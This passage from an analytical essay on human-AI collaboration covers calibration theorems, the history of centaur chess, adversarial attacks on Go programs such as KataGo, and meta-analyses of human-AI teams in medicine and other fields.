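A hybrid can also do worse than its machine part even when both partners are calibrated: of the patients to whom a partner gives a 90% chance of being ill, 90% really are ill. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that any fixed rule for turning such partners' estimates into a yes or a no will, in some settings, do worse than the less accurate partner, unless it follows the same partner in essentially every case. The only exception that matters is a case in which the other partner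 is completely certain.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. A doctor and a program each estimate the chance that a patient is ill:

| Patients | Doctor's estimate | Program's estimate | Actually ill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 90% | 90% | Yes |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | No |
| 3 | 40% | 90% | No |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | Yes |

The doctor and the program are both calibrated. The doctor estimates a 90% chance of illness for 30 patients, of whom 27 are ill, and a 40% chance for five, of whom two are ill. The program's totals are the same. If each calls a patient ill when the estimate is above 50%, each gets 30 of the 35 right. But following whoever is more confident gets only 27 right, because the more confident partner is wrong in all six disagreements. Averaging the two estimates also gets 27 right.

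The theorem implies that no rule like averaging is safe everywhere, so a person can't guarantee a good result just by knowing how sure she is and how sure the machine is. This doesn't mean that teams rarely gain, since averaging works well in many settings, particularly when the partners' errors are independent.

### Restoring the guarantee

A record of past cases can supply the missing knowledge. Someone who had seen the outcomes for many patients like these 35 would learn to answer "healthy" whenever the doctor and the program disagree and "ill" whenever both estimate 40%, and would get all 35 right. A program can also learn from such a record which cases to hand to a person, an approach called learning to defer. If the record is large enough and new cases resemble the old ones, the program will hand over only the cases where the person does better, and the hybrid will again be at least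 as good as its machine part.

A disciplined person can manage without such a program by using the exception for certainty. She lets the machine decide unless it makes an obvious error, such as predicting that a man with a broken leg will go to the cinema. Peng and colleagues suggest this division of work themselves, but they stress that being very confident isn't enough. In their theorem, certainty means being right every time, and many people feel certain even when they are wrong.

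So she should have to prove that her overrides help, and the proof takes longer as the machine improves. With the 99.9% machine, she has to be right in more than 91.7% of the cases she flags. By the statistical rule that Lijo uses for audits, she needs 35 correct overrides in a row to establish this with 95% confidence, which takes about 3,200 cases at her rate of flagging. With the 99.99% machine, she needs 335 in a row, which takes about 33,000 cases. When the developer releases a new version, her old record may no longer apply. Ferrario and colleagues note that researchers have a poor understanding of how well a team's advantage survives such updates.

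Under a rule like this, the person still contributes, because some answers would be worse without her. But she can't raise accuracy by more than the machine's error rate. If the machine is right 99.9% of the time, she can add at most a tenth of a percentage point. In a million diagnoses, that is up to 1,000 more patients diagnosed correctly, which may well be worth paying for.

It may not cost much either. Suppose a rule sends her one case in 1,000, the machine would have been wrong in half of those cases, and she always gets them right. If a missed error wastes 600 minutes, the five minutes she spends on each case save 300 minutes on average. Checking all 1,000 cases this way would take her more than 80 hours and catch about one error. A person who sees only the right cases can therefore be worth her wage long after a person who checks everything has become too expensive. But choosing which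 cases she should see is now the difficult judgment, and the machine can make it too.

Even this role would disappear if the machine were perfect. Ferrario and colleagues point out that no team can beat a perfect machine, although a person who defers to it does no harm. The never-worse argument would then be true, but the person's wage would take money from a fixed budget without improving the results.

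A commenter on *Cyborg Periods* notes that people's preferences and feedback would remain very valuable even to a machine that outperforms them, and leaves open whether such a system belongs in the hybrid period or the machine period. The system is a hybrid only if people give that feedback during the work, as the architect's client does.

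## Chess: the longest record of hybrids against machines

People and chess programs have played as teams since 1998, so chess has the longest record of hybrids competing with machines. The record is also unusually clear, because every game has a definite result and ratings put people and programs on roughly the same scale. Both players see the whole board, so a person has almost no private information to contribute. A person can help only by making different mistakes than the program does or by making better use of the program's time.

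### From León to freestyle chess

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. In a 2010 essay, he recalled that contests between grandmasters and computers were interesting only from about 1994 to 2004, because the machines were too weak before then and too strong afterward.

In 1998 Kasparov tried playing with a computer instead of against one. In León, Spain, he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov each had a PC running a chess program during their games. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they tied 3–3. Kasparov thought the programs had cancelled out his advantage in calculation by protecting both players from tactical blunders.

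In León both sides were hybrids, so the match couldn't show whether a hybrid beats a program playing alone. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008 that could test this, because programs were allowed to enter without a human partner. In freestyle chess, entrants may use any help they like, and a human–program team is called a centaur.

Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first one. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters in the field. Under the rating system, a player who is d points weaker than an opponent expects to score

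1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. At a gap of 1,000 points, that is about one point in 300 games. But the amateurs had three ordinary computers running four different programs, and they won the final 2.5–1.5 against a grandmaster and his even higher-rated partner, who had computers too. Some people suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping them, which he denied.

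Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" beats a strong computer alone, and also a strong human with a machine and a worse process. By process he meant the amateurs' skill at getting their computers to look deeply into the right positions.

One tournament is weak support for such a general rule. If two equal teams play four games and half of all games end in draws, a given team will score at least 2.5 points about 36% of the time. The amateurs also had to win their way to the final, so luck alone is unlikely to explain their victory. But Kasparov inferred from the victory that their process was better. Nobody measured the process, and having four programs to compare may partly explain the result.

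*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) provides better evidence that chess skill mattered little in these teams. The study followed 112 players through ordinary tournaments, centaur tournaments and tournaments in which programs chose all the moves. In ordinary chess, a player whose rating was 183 points higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur games this advantage almost disappeared. Some people consistently got better results with machines than other people did, but this skill was unrelated, or even negatively related, to their chess ability.

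So Kasparov was probably right that a good operator could beat a good chess player. We can't tell from this whether the operator's team would beat a program alone, because Krakowski and colleagues compared players within each kind of tournament. Part of the operator's skill was also in selecting and tuning programs before the game, which helps a program even when it then plays by itself.

### A machine takes first place

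The clearest early success for a program alone came in June 2007, in the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament. Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster who competed in it, reported in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) that "Mission Control", the program Rybka running on 32 processors, finished first among 112 entrants. It won five games, drew three and lost none.

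Five of the ten qualifiers were programs playing alone. About half of the entrants let their programs play automatically, so programs alone qualified at about the same rate as centaurs. None of the grandmasters qualified.

The machine had done much worse in the previous tournament, where it reached the final and finished second to last. Its owner blamed software bugs, lost connections and a bad move in its stored openings. Finalists also had time to prepare for a program they knew, whereas Nickel, who met Mission Control in the qualifier, did not know whether it was a program or a centaur. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that centaurs consistently took first place across the eight tournaments, although programs were by then stronger than any unaided person.

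### How much better the teams played

Winners' lists depend on luck and on who enters. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan looked at the quality of the moves instead. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used Stockfish 4, a program released in August 2013, to judge 850 freestyle performances and about as many by programs in computer-only events from 2005 to 2008. A performance was usually one entrant's games in one event. He used three measures:

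- how often the entrant chose the same move as Stockfish
- the average error, meaning how much worse the entrant's moves were than Stockfish's own choices, by Stockfish's evaluation
- a scaled average error, which counts a mistake for less when one side is already well ahead

Freestyle entrants did far better at matching Stockfish's moves, producing 85 of the 100 best performances. Equally good groups would have produced about 50 each. On the two error measures, freestyle entrants produced slightly under half of the best performances.

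The 85 probably overstates their advantage. Regan, Biswas and Zhou later found in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (2014) that freestyle teams steered their games into more forcing positions, with only one good move. Strong players of every kind find that move, so teams in such positions match Stockfish more often without playing better. The freestyle group also included programs that had entered alone, which makes the comparison less clear.

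Judging chess with a program introduces its own bias. Regan's earlier version of the study, from 2010, used Rybka 3, and many freestyle teams had played with older versions of Rybka. Rybka 3 may have rated those teams' moves too highly, so he switched to Stockfish. But Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players had. Regan argued that this was enough to detect differences in overall quality. Even so, if a person found a good move that was too deep for Stockfish to evaluate correctly in that time, it would count as an error, and people could help most by finding such moves.

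Regan and colleagues also turned the quality of play into estimated ratings:

| | All moves | First 60 moves of each game |
|---|---|---|
| Freestyle finals, 2007–08 | 3106 | 3112 |
| Programs alone, 2007–08 | 2985 | 3056 |
| Programs alone, 2013 | 3083 | 3096 |

Each estimate has a margin of error of roughly 20 to 30 points. Over whole games, the freestyle finalists were 121 points ahead of the programs of their time, enough to score about 67% against them. The programs' games tended to run much longer, and counting only the first 60 moves shrinks the lead to 56 points, enough to score about 58%.

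Part of that lead came from hardware. Each program in the 2007–08 comparison ran on a single processor core, while freestyle teams could use as many machines as they could get. A fair test would have let a program playing without humans use the same computers as the team.

By 2013, programs alone had nearly caught up with the freestyle finalists of 2007–08, so the human partners, together with any extra hardware, had added roughly as much as five or six years of progress in programs. Regan and colleagues concluded that the teams' advantage had gone, but the comparison doesn't show this, because a team in 2013 would have used the programs of 2013.

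### What the people were doing

In 2013 Tyler Cowen, whose book *Average Is Over* had presented freestyle chess as a model for future work, asked on his blog whether its best days were over. His post, Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?*, lists four things a person could add:

1. She can direct the program's search towards promising moves and away from pointless ones.
2. She can notice where programs disagree and have them look deeper there.
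3. She can manage the clock, for example by telling the program to make an obvious move at once.
4. She can learn which openings an opposing program has stored and set a trap for it.

Cowen thought all of these would get harder to exploit as programs improved, except watching for disagreements. A program that searches well needs less direction, one that manages its own time doesn't need a person to hurry it, and one that varies its openings is harder to trap.

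He thought disagreements between programs would remain useful for longer, but people would have to look deeper and deeper to find serious ones, and would find it harder to know which program to trust. Older programs had recognisable weaknesses, such as Deep Blue's trouble with blocked pawns, and someone who knew them could tell when to ignore the program's advice. When all the programs are close to perfect, she has much less information for making that judgment.

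A game from 2014 shows how a person could help by directing a program's search. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes how Erdogan Günes, playing Black with computer help, missed a winning queen check. Several programs rated the check as no better than a draw, so he exchanged queens and reached an equal ending. In later tests, Houdini took 80 minutes to find anything promising in the check, and Stockfish took three minutes. But when somebody entered the check and the next few obvious moves by hand, Stockfish found the rook sacrifice that made the check work in about half a minute.

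So a person who guessed where to look could have saved her program a lot of time. Günes trusted his programs and didn't look.

### Why the edge disappeared first in fast games

Guessing where to look takes time, because the person has to study the position, enter a line of moves, wait for the program and compare the result with the alternatives. In freestyle games, each player typically got 60 minutes plus 15 seconds for every move. In a 60-move game that comes to 75 seconds a move, enough to try a line or two. An earlier freestyle event in 2004 gave players seven minutes plus two seconds a move, or about nine seconds a move over a game of the same length, which leaves a person time to do little more than accept the program's choice.

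The human partner also slows the program down. Nickel notes that a program playing alone calculates during its opponent's turn and replies at once if it has predicted the move. A centaur loses time while the human operates the software, and the human sometimes interrupts an analysis just before it would have found the best move.

When players have days for each move, these delays hardly matter. The person can explore hundreds of lines and go back to the ones that look odd. A program also benefits from extra time, but each doubling of its search tends to improve its play less than the one before.

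The organisers of the third freestyle tournament lengthened the games to give people more opportunity for analysis, and in 2007 many players wanted them longer still. Cowen reported in 2013 that some members of an online forum for Rybka users thought people no longer helped at 90 minutes a game but still did at a day per move. He added that people had been unable to help for some time at 30 or 60 seconds a game.

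In the Freestyle Battle of 2014, 30 entrants played with 90 minutes each plus 15 seconds a move. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs led programs playing alone by 53.5 points to 42.5, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses.

That lead came partly from the centaurs having White, and so the first move, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 20 of their 24 wins with White. If they had played White in half the games and kept their actual scoring rate with each colour, they would have scored about 54%, a lead of roughly 30 rating points. Chance could easily produce a lead of that size in 96 games between equal sides.

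The result also depended on the machine. Two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran a private program on unusually powerful computers, and it matched the centaurs, winning four games, losing four and drawing 22. Against the other programs, centaurs scored about 58%. A person could still improve on an ordinary setup, but more computing power seems to have helped about as much.

A centaur did win the tournament. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) reports that the Englishman Anson Williams and his team of helpers finished a point ahead of the field. But people also lost their teams points by making mistakes. Juan Molina, who played in the tournament, went through the games afterwards, and his *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (2014) lists seven in which somebody entered the wrong move. In one, which should have been a draw, a mistyped queen move allowed checkmate.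 Even a team that copies the program's move has to enter it correctly. Software bugs spoiled some games too, so running a program alone did not rule out accidents.

### Correspondence chess

People held their edge longest in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about each move. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes how that edge shrank.

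Before strong programs existed, the best players won often. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, and Edwards won a North American event in 1996 with nine more wins than losses. Strong programs later made wins rarer, but for years Edwards could still win by out-researching his opponents.

In one game, programs recommended castling because it left White a pawn ahead, but they didn't detect that Black could then block the position and draw. Edwards found a rook move that led to a different ending, which he won. In 2017 he beat the Russian correspondence champion with a bishop move that seems at first to lose a piece. A person had the idea, and a computer confirmed it. His opponents had programs too, so these wins are good evidence that a person could still find things the programs missed.

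Edwards dates the change to the couple of years before he wrote, when programs such as Leela and Stockfish 16 began to evaluate positions with neural networks. Some strong tournaments now end without any wins. Edwards won the 32nd championship with two wins, one of which came from a clerical error, so the human part of the opposing team had become a liability.

In another game from that championship, Edwards tried a plan he thought the programs would not foresee, which was to lure one of his opponent's pawns forward a step at a time and then regroup his own pieces for a decisive attack. One of those steps took 37 moves. He believed he could force the next step, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50 such moves. He tried something else and drew. He thinks slow plans like this may be the main hope people have left.

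Nickel (2025) reports in *Not all draws are the same* that by November 2025 about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments were ending in draws. He therefore organised a tournament to test a scoring system devised by Venceslav Rutar. A win earns five points and a loss none. In a draw, a player who has more material at the end gets three points and the opponent gets one; if material is equal, each gets two. Thirteen players, ten of them correspondence grandmasters, were due to start their 78 games on 15 November.

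The new system could separate players whose games all end in draws. It would not settle whether people help, because every entrant can use programs and none of the results would show how a program does alone. Having more material also doesn't always mean a player has played better, since, as one reader objected under Nickel's article, the side with less material is sometimes winning.

### Programs as judges between programs

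Of the contributions on Cowen's list, deciding between programs that disagree was the most likely to last. But in February 2024 he wrote in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* that programs had been too strong for years for a human judge to make sense. Different designs still have different strengths, so it matters which program to follow in a given position, but another program now makes that choice. His example was a Google DeepMind system that combines up to ten versions of its AlphaZero program, each trained for a different strategy. It played better than AlphaZero alone and did better on puzzles designed to confuse chess programs.

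Shoresh and Loewenstein tried to find out what a good judge needs to know. They built a simulated centaur from two programs. One, called Maia, imitates human players and has a rating of about 1900. The other was a version of Leela, which learned only by playing against itself. When the two disagreed, a third party chose between their moves. The team played 1,000 games against Stockfish under each kind of judge, with these average scores per game:

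| Team | Score |
|---|---|
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Both, with a strong chess program as judge | 0.48–0.50 |
| Both, with a network trained to choose between them | 0.54 |
| Both, with a judge that can simulate the rest of the game | 0.80 |

The strong chess program would have scored 0.94 if it had played its own moves. As a judge, it did worse than a network that hadn't been taught the rules of chess and didn't see the two suggested moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein think the program's expertise misled it, because it judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, when Maia and Leela would have to. The network had learned from past games which partner does better in which kind of position. It had also learned a little chess, such as paying more attention to pieces under attack. Judging between partners is therefore a separate skill from playing well,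 which fits what Krakowski and colleagues found among people.

They then gave Maia stronger and stronger partners. The chess program and the trained network could each still make the team better than Leela alone when Leela was moderately stronger, but neither could with the two strongest versions. Only the judge that simulated the rest of the game still gave the team an advantage, and it required exact knowledge of how the opponent would reply, which no real player has.

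So a weaker, human-like player can still find better moves than a much stronger program, but these moves are few and hard to recognise. The never-worse argument met the same difficulty with diagnoses. The experiment involved no real people, though, and real centaurs also used their programs to explore new lines, rather than only picking one of two moves.

### How long the hybrid period lasted

Critics of Kasparov's and Cowen's optimism say the hybrid period in chess lasted barely a decade. They think it would have been even shorter if companies had kept investing in computer chess after Deep Blue, or if the freestyle tournaments had continued against better programs. Kasparov himself reports that IBM shut down its project after the 1997 match and that other projects lost their sponsors, which supports the point about investment.

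In games of an hour or two, hybrids kept an advantage over programs alone for about a decade. People helped in 1998 and probably still did in 2008, but by 2014 their advantage was too small to measure reliably. In correspondence chess the advantage lasted closer to two decades, because in 2017 Edwards was still beating opponents with ideas their programs had missed, and he reports that the real change came only around 2021. This evidence is less direct, since hybrids played other hybrids and nobody entered a program alone for comparison.

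Marginal Revolution's *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017) responded to AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess starting from random play. AlphaZero had shown its strength against another program, with no person on either side. This was only indirect evidence about centaurs, because a stronger program can also be a stronger partner.

A clean test would match a person using a program against the same program alone, on the same hardware, with each side playing White equally often. At the draw rate of 2014, it would take about 400 games to have a good chance of detecting a 30-point rating advantage. When 98% of games are drawn, even a side that wins all the others scores only 51%, which corresponds to seven rating points. About 250 games would produce five decisive ones, and even if one side won all five, it would have a one in 32 chance of doing so against an equal opponent. Researchers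 have had little interest in running such tests. Ciancarini and Pareschi, who mapped 84 recent studies of chess, list collaboration between people and AI among the less explored subjects.

Humans may therefore still make a small contribution even when games end in draws. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, two nearly perfect players will draw nearly every game, even if one has a human partner who understands some positions better. This contribution makes little difference to someone who wants to win chess tournaments, but it could matter more in other work. Most work, such as developing a vaccine or writing a business plan, can nearly always be improved, so even a small human contribution could remain useful.

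In other ways, chess favored hybrids. Correspondence players had days to think, could buy the same programs as everyone else and didn't have to justify their wages. People who cited the freestyle tournaments as a sign that workers and machines would stay partners should give the same weight to what happened afterwards.

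## Go and other games: how long people kept adding something

Chess programs improved slowly enough for people to remain useful partners for about a decade. Go programs took about two years to go from needing a head start against professionals to beating the world's top player, which left much less time for a hybrid to be the best player.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. As in chess, both players see the whole board.

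### From Lee Sedol to AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without human games and beat the version that played Lee 100–0. The critics who say the hybrid period in chess lasted barely a decade say it lasted a year at most in Go. In their view, a champion in 2016 could still have spotted some of AlphaGo's misjudgments, such as the one that led to its one loss to Lee, but by May 2017 a human partner would only have made it weaker.

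Most of the evidence for the second half of this claim comes from games played in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017. Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, lost all three of his games to AlphaGo, though American Go Association (2017) reported that he thought he had been close to winning the second. According to Sixth Tone (2017), he told reporters that the program had played "more like a human" a year earlier and now played like "a god of Go". Five world champions who discussed their moves together also lost to it. These results show how far unaided people had fallen behind, but a weaker player can still be a useful partner to a program.

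One game in Wuzhen did involve hybrids. The professionals Lian Xiao and Gu Li each had AlphaGo as a teammate, and Lian's team won (International Go Federation, *Go summit in Wuzhen to keep going*). DeepMind (2017) presented the game as a sign of how people could use AI to find new insights. But both sides were hybrids, as in León, so the game didn't test whether a hybrid could beat AlphaGo alone. Teammates also had to alternate moves, so each professional had to choose half of his team's moves, whereas the human in a chess centaur can leave nearly all of them to the program.

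The game did include one clear override. According to Surf Wiki, Gu's AlphaGo proposed resigning after move 198, and Gu refused. His team lost 22 moves later, so the refusal didn't change the result.

About 14 months passed between the Lee match and Wuzhen, so a year is a reasonable guess for the hybrid period in match play. It remains a guess because none of these games compared a team with its own program. AlphaGo Zero showed that a program can train without human games, but not that a person can't help during play. A program that learns only from itself can also fail to learn something that a person could have pointed out.

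### The flaw in the best programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such gaps in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves and could use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. Training it took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

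The adversary lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the stones.

The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any person. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions a move, which would take over an hour a move on a good home computer. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, and it beats KataGo only by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudges.

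Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's co-authors, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After further training against the repaired program, it was winning again, in 47% of games, with a slightly different version of the same attack.

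Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two others. For each, they trained new adversaries and counted how often these won when the defending program examined 65,536 positions a move:

| Repair | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Adding attack positions to KataGo's training (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | 42% |
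| Building a new program on a different type of neural network | 78% |

They also found an unrelated trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games against a late-2023 version, though it worked less well when KataGo searched further.

A later design by Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combines two types of network so that the program takes in more of the board at once. On 24 games from the original attack, it cut the attack's chance of success from about 70% to 24%. That figure doesn't show how the design would perform against an adversary trained to beat it, and the earlier repairs failed against such adversaries.

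David Wu, KataGo's creator, said in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (published in March 2026) that the program now evaluates the vast majority of these positions correctly. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because large ring-shaped groups can combine with other features of the board in too many ways for training to cover them all.

Without such tricks, even the best player needs a head start to win. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a head start of two stones. According to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, he said before the match that winning an even game was currently impossible. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) puts the value of his head start at about 18.5 points. He won the last game by 11.5, so KataGo gained only about seven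 points on him over some 110 moves each. Most of his moves must therefore have been nearly as good as the program's. To improve on KataGo as its partner, he would have to find moves better than its own and recognize that they were better.

Shin also thought KataGo takes too few desperate risks when it is behind. A human partner might know which risky moves would confuse a human opponent, but that knowledge would help much less against another machine.

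### Could a person have guarded the program?

Suppose a person sits beside KataGo, watches for ring-shaped groups and otherwise leaves every move to the program. If one opponent in 20 uses the attack and it works 97% of the time, KataGo alone would lose almost 5% of its games to it. A person who always saw the attack coming would save nearly all of those games, but would add nothing against opponents who don't know the attack.

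This override is unusually easy to get right. A ring-shaped group is a rare exception that a person can recognise, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, and Tseng and colleagues say that people can easily teach novices to defend against the attack. People also find the new variants about as easy to handle as the old one, but each new variant has beaten the retrained programs. Wu thinks people can learn the idea from a few examples, while a neural network needs a great many.

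A second Go program would have been a poor substitute for the guard, because the ring attack also works against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and several other strong Go programs. In chess, a person could watch for disagreements between programs, but programs that share a blind spot will often make the same wrong judgment.

But a program discovered the flaw. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it before. For about three years, a human partner could have improved KataGo's play by watching for rings, but nobody knew to do so. Now that people know, they could also train a program to warn of rings. The experiments used people as attackers, so measuring how much a human partner helps would still require a match between KataGo with a partner and KataGo alone.

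Better evidence that people and Go programs can achieve synergy comes from problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from the early 1700s. One side has a string of more than a dozen stones that the other side could capture immediately, but capturing it too early loses a larger fight. This almost never happens in ordinary games, and ordinary programs misjudge it badly. Wu wrote on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street that he trained KataGo for a week on this one position and it found several new moves. Volunteers then continued the training for months, trying their own ideas and using the program to look for flaws in them.

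Wu said that for a time the combined analysis was "a little better than either one alone". By early 2022, after about 11 months of training, the volunteers had a main line of 205 moves in which White wins by one point. So people were probably still adding something in Go almost five years after Wuzhen, though this rests on one expert's judgment about one problem. Like correspondence chess players, the volunteers had plenty of time. They also chose what the program should practise, which a player cannot do during a game.

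### Poker, Dota 2 and Diplomacy

Poker players can't see each other's cards, so a good player has to be unpredictable. In 2017 the program Libratus beat four top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold 'em. It relied on counterfactual regret minimisation, a method in which a program plays against itself and shifts towards the choices that would have done better. In a two-player game, the program's average strategy approaches one that no opponent can beat in the long run. Wang and colleagues suggest that the same method might protect Go programs, though it is hard to scale to such large games.

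A strategy that nobody can beat doesn't necessarily win as much as possible. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each option at random a third of the time breaks even against everyone, including someone who always plays rock. A person who notices that habit can switch to paper and win every round. A poker player could likewise increase a program's winnings against weak opponents by spotting their habits. Against another program that plays almost perfectly, she would find no habits to exploit, and any change she made to her own program's strategy would make it easier to beat.

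Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five fight in real time. In April 2019 the program OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0, in a version with a limited choice of characters. The program chose an action seven or eight times a second, so a human partner could not have approved each one and could have contributed only to slower decisions, such as when to attack. At the same event, people and copies of the program played together in an exhibition game, but both teams were mixed, as in León and Wuzhen, so the game did not test a mixed team against the program alone.

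In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate alliances and then move their armies at the same time. Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games against people in 2022 and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. This doesn't show that it was better than the best people, so hybrids may not yet have faced a superior machine in Diplomacy.

None of these landmark matches set a human–machine team against machines alone, so they can't show whether there was a hybrid period or how long it lasted.

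| Game | Year machines passed the best people | Evidence for a hybrid period | Length | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, an hour or two per game | 1997 | Centaurs won tournaments that programs also entered | About ten years | Fair; hardware differed |
| Chess by correspondence | Unclear | Players won with ideas that programs had missed | Almost 20 years | Indirect |
| Go, match play | 2016 | Lee won one game of five | Perhaps a year | Weak |
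| Go, long analysis | Unclear | Joint work on one old problem | Perhaps until 2022 | One expert's judgment |
| Poker, two players | 2017 | None from the landmark match | Unknown | None |
| Dota 2, limited version | 2019 | Exhibition with mixed teams on both sides | Unknown | Very weak |
| Diplomacy | Not shown by 2022 | None from Cicero's games | Unknown | None |

Of the games discussed here, only chess has a reasonable record of how long people kept adding something to the machine's play. In chess they did so for a decade, but Go suggests that this is not a general rule. In both games, people seem to have stayed useful for longer when they had more time to think.

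### What games leave out

The rules of Go stay the same throughout a game, and the board shows all the information that matters. A tax adviser has to deal with new laws and with clients who leave out relevant facts. People should therefore be harder to replace in most work than in games, which suggests longer hybrid periods. Tseng and colleagues likewise expect blind spots to be harder to remove in open-ended work than in Go. But fixed rules also protect the human role, because nobody may change the game to suit a program. Employers can redesign a job to remove the step that needed a person.

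Games also have clear scores, so programs can learn which moves worked and researchers can tell when the human partner has stopped helping. Where people disagree about what a good result is, as with a school curriculum, machines have less to learn from and people may stay useful for longer. It is also harder to notice when people are no longer useful, which can make the hybrid period look longer than it is.

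Machines can easily get practice at games. KataGo's public training run has produced more than 93 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day over 25,000 years. Nobody can run 93 million drug trials or start 93 million companies to see which ones fail. If people learn more than machines from a few examples, they have an advantage where practice is scarce, which also suggests that hybrids will stay competitive for longer outside games. That advantage shrinks wherever a machine can practise in a good simulator or learn from existing records of people's work.

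## Experiments in medicine, forecasting, software and research

Outside games, researchers have often scored the person, the machine and the two together on the same task, a comparison that was missing in Go. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the hybrids did worse than the better of the two partners working alone.

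On average, the hybrids scored below the better partner working alone, with g = −0.23. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of the scores), with a small correction for experiments with few participants. Dividing by the spread puts experiments scored in percentages and in minutes on the same scale. If the standard deviation is ten points and the better partner averages 72.3, a hybrid with g = −0.23 averages 70. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.39 to −0.07, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance. The hybrids outscored unaided people by g = 0.64.

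The average combines very different results:

| Comparisons | Hybrid against the better partner (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Person stronger alone | +0.46 |
| Machine stronger alone | −0.54 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or picture | +0.19 |

The gain for creative work is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Whether the human or the machine was stronger mattered even more than the kind of task.

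In the hotel-review experiment, people scored 55%, the program 73% and the two together 69%. A similar experiment with bird pictures had the same set-up and a program that was also 73% accurate, but people identified 81% of the birds on their own and 90% with the program's help.

If the person's mistakes and the program's were unrelated in both experiments, someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored about 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. Those scores are about 15 and 14 points higher than the better partner achieved alone. People using the program actually scored four points below the better partner on the reviews and nine points above on the birds. Under this assumption, the possible gains were nearly equal, so the difference came almost entirely from how well people chose. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better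 at deciding when to trust themselves. Someone who spots fake reviews only slightly better than chance would have little basis for overruling a program.

They attribute the result for creative tasks to how naturally such work divides. A person can decide what a picture should be about and leave the routine details to the machine. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then had the final say. The person also had the final say in more than 95% of all the systems in the meta-analysis. Only three experiments assigned separate sub-tasks in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could also be due to chance. The overall loss therefore mainly describes systems in which a machine advises and a person decides.

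Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of the experiments also predate the leading language models and often used simple classifiers. The loss seemed to be fading, too. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.

### What language models changed

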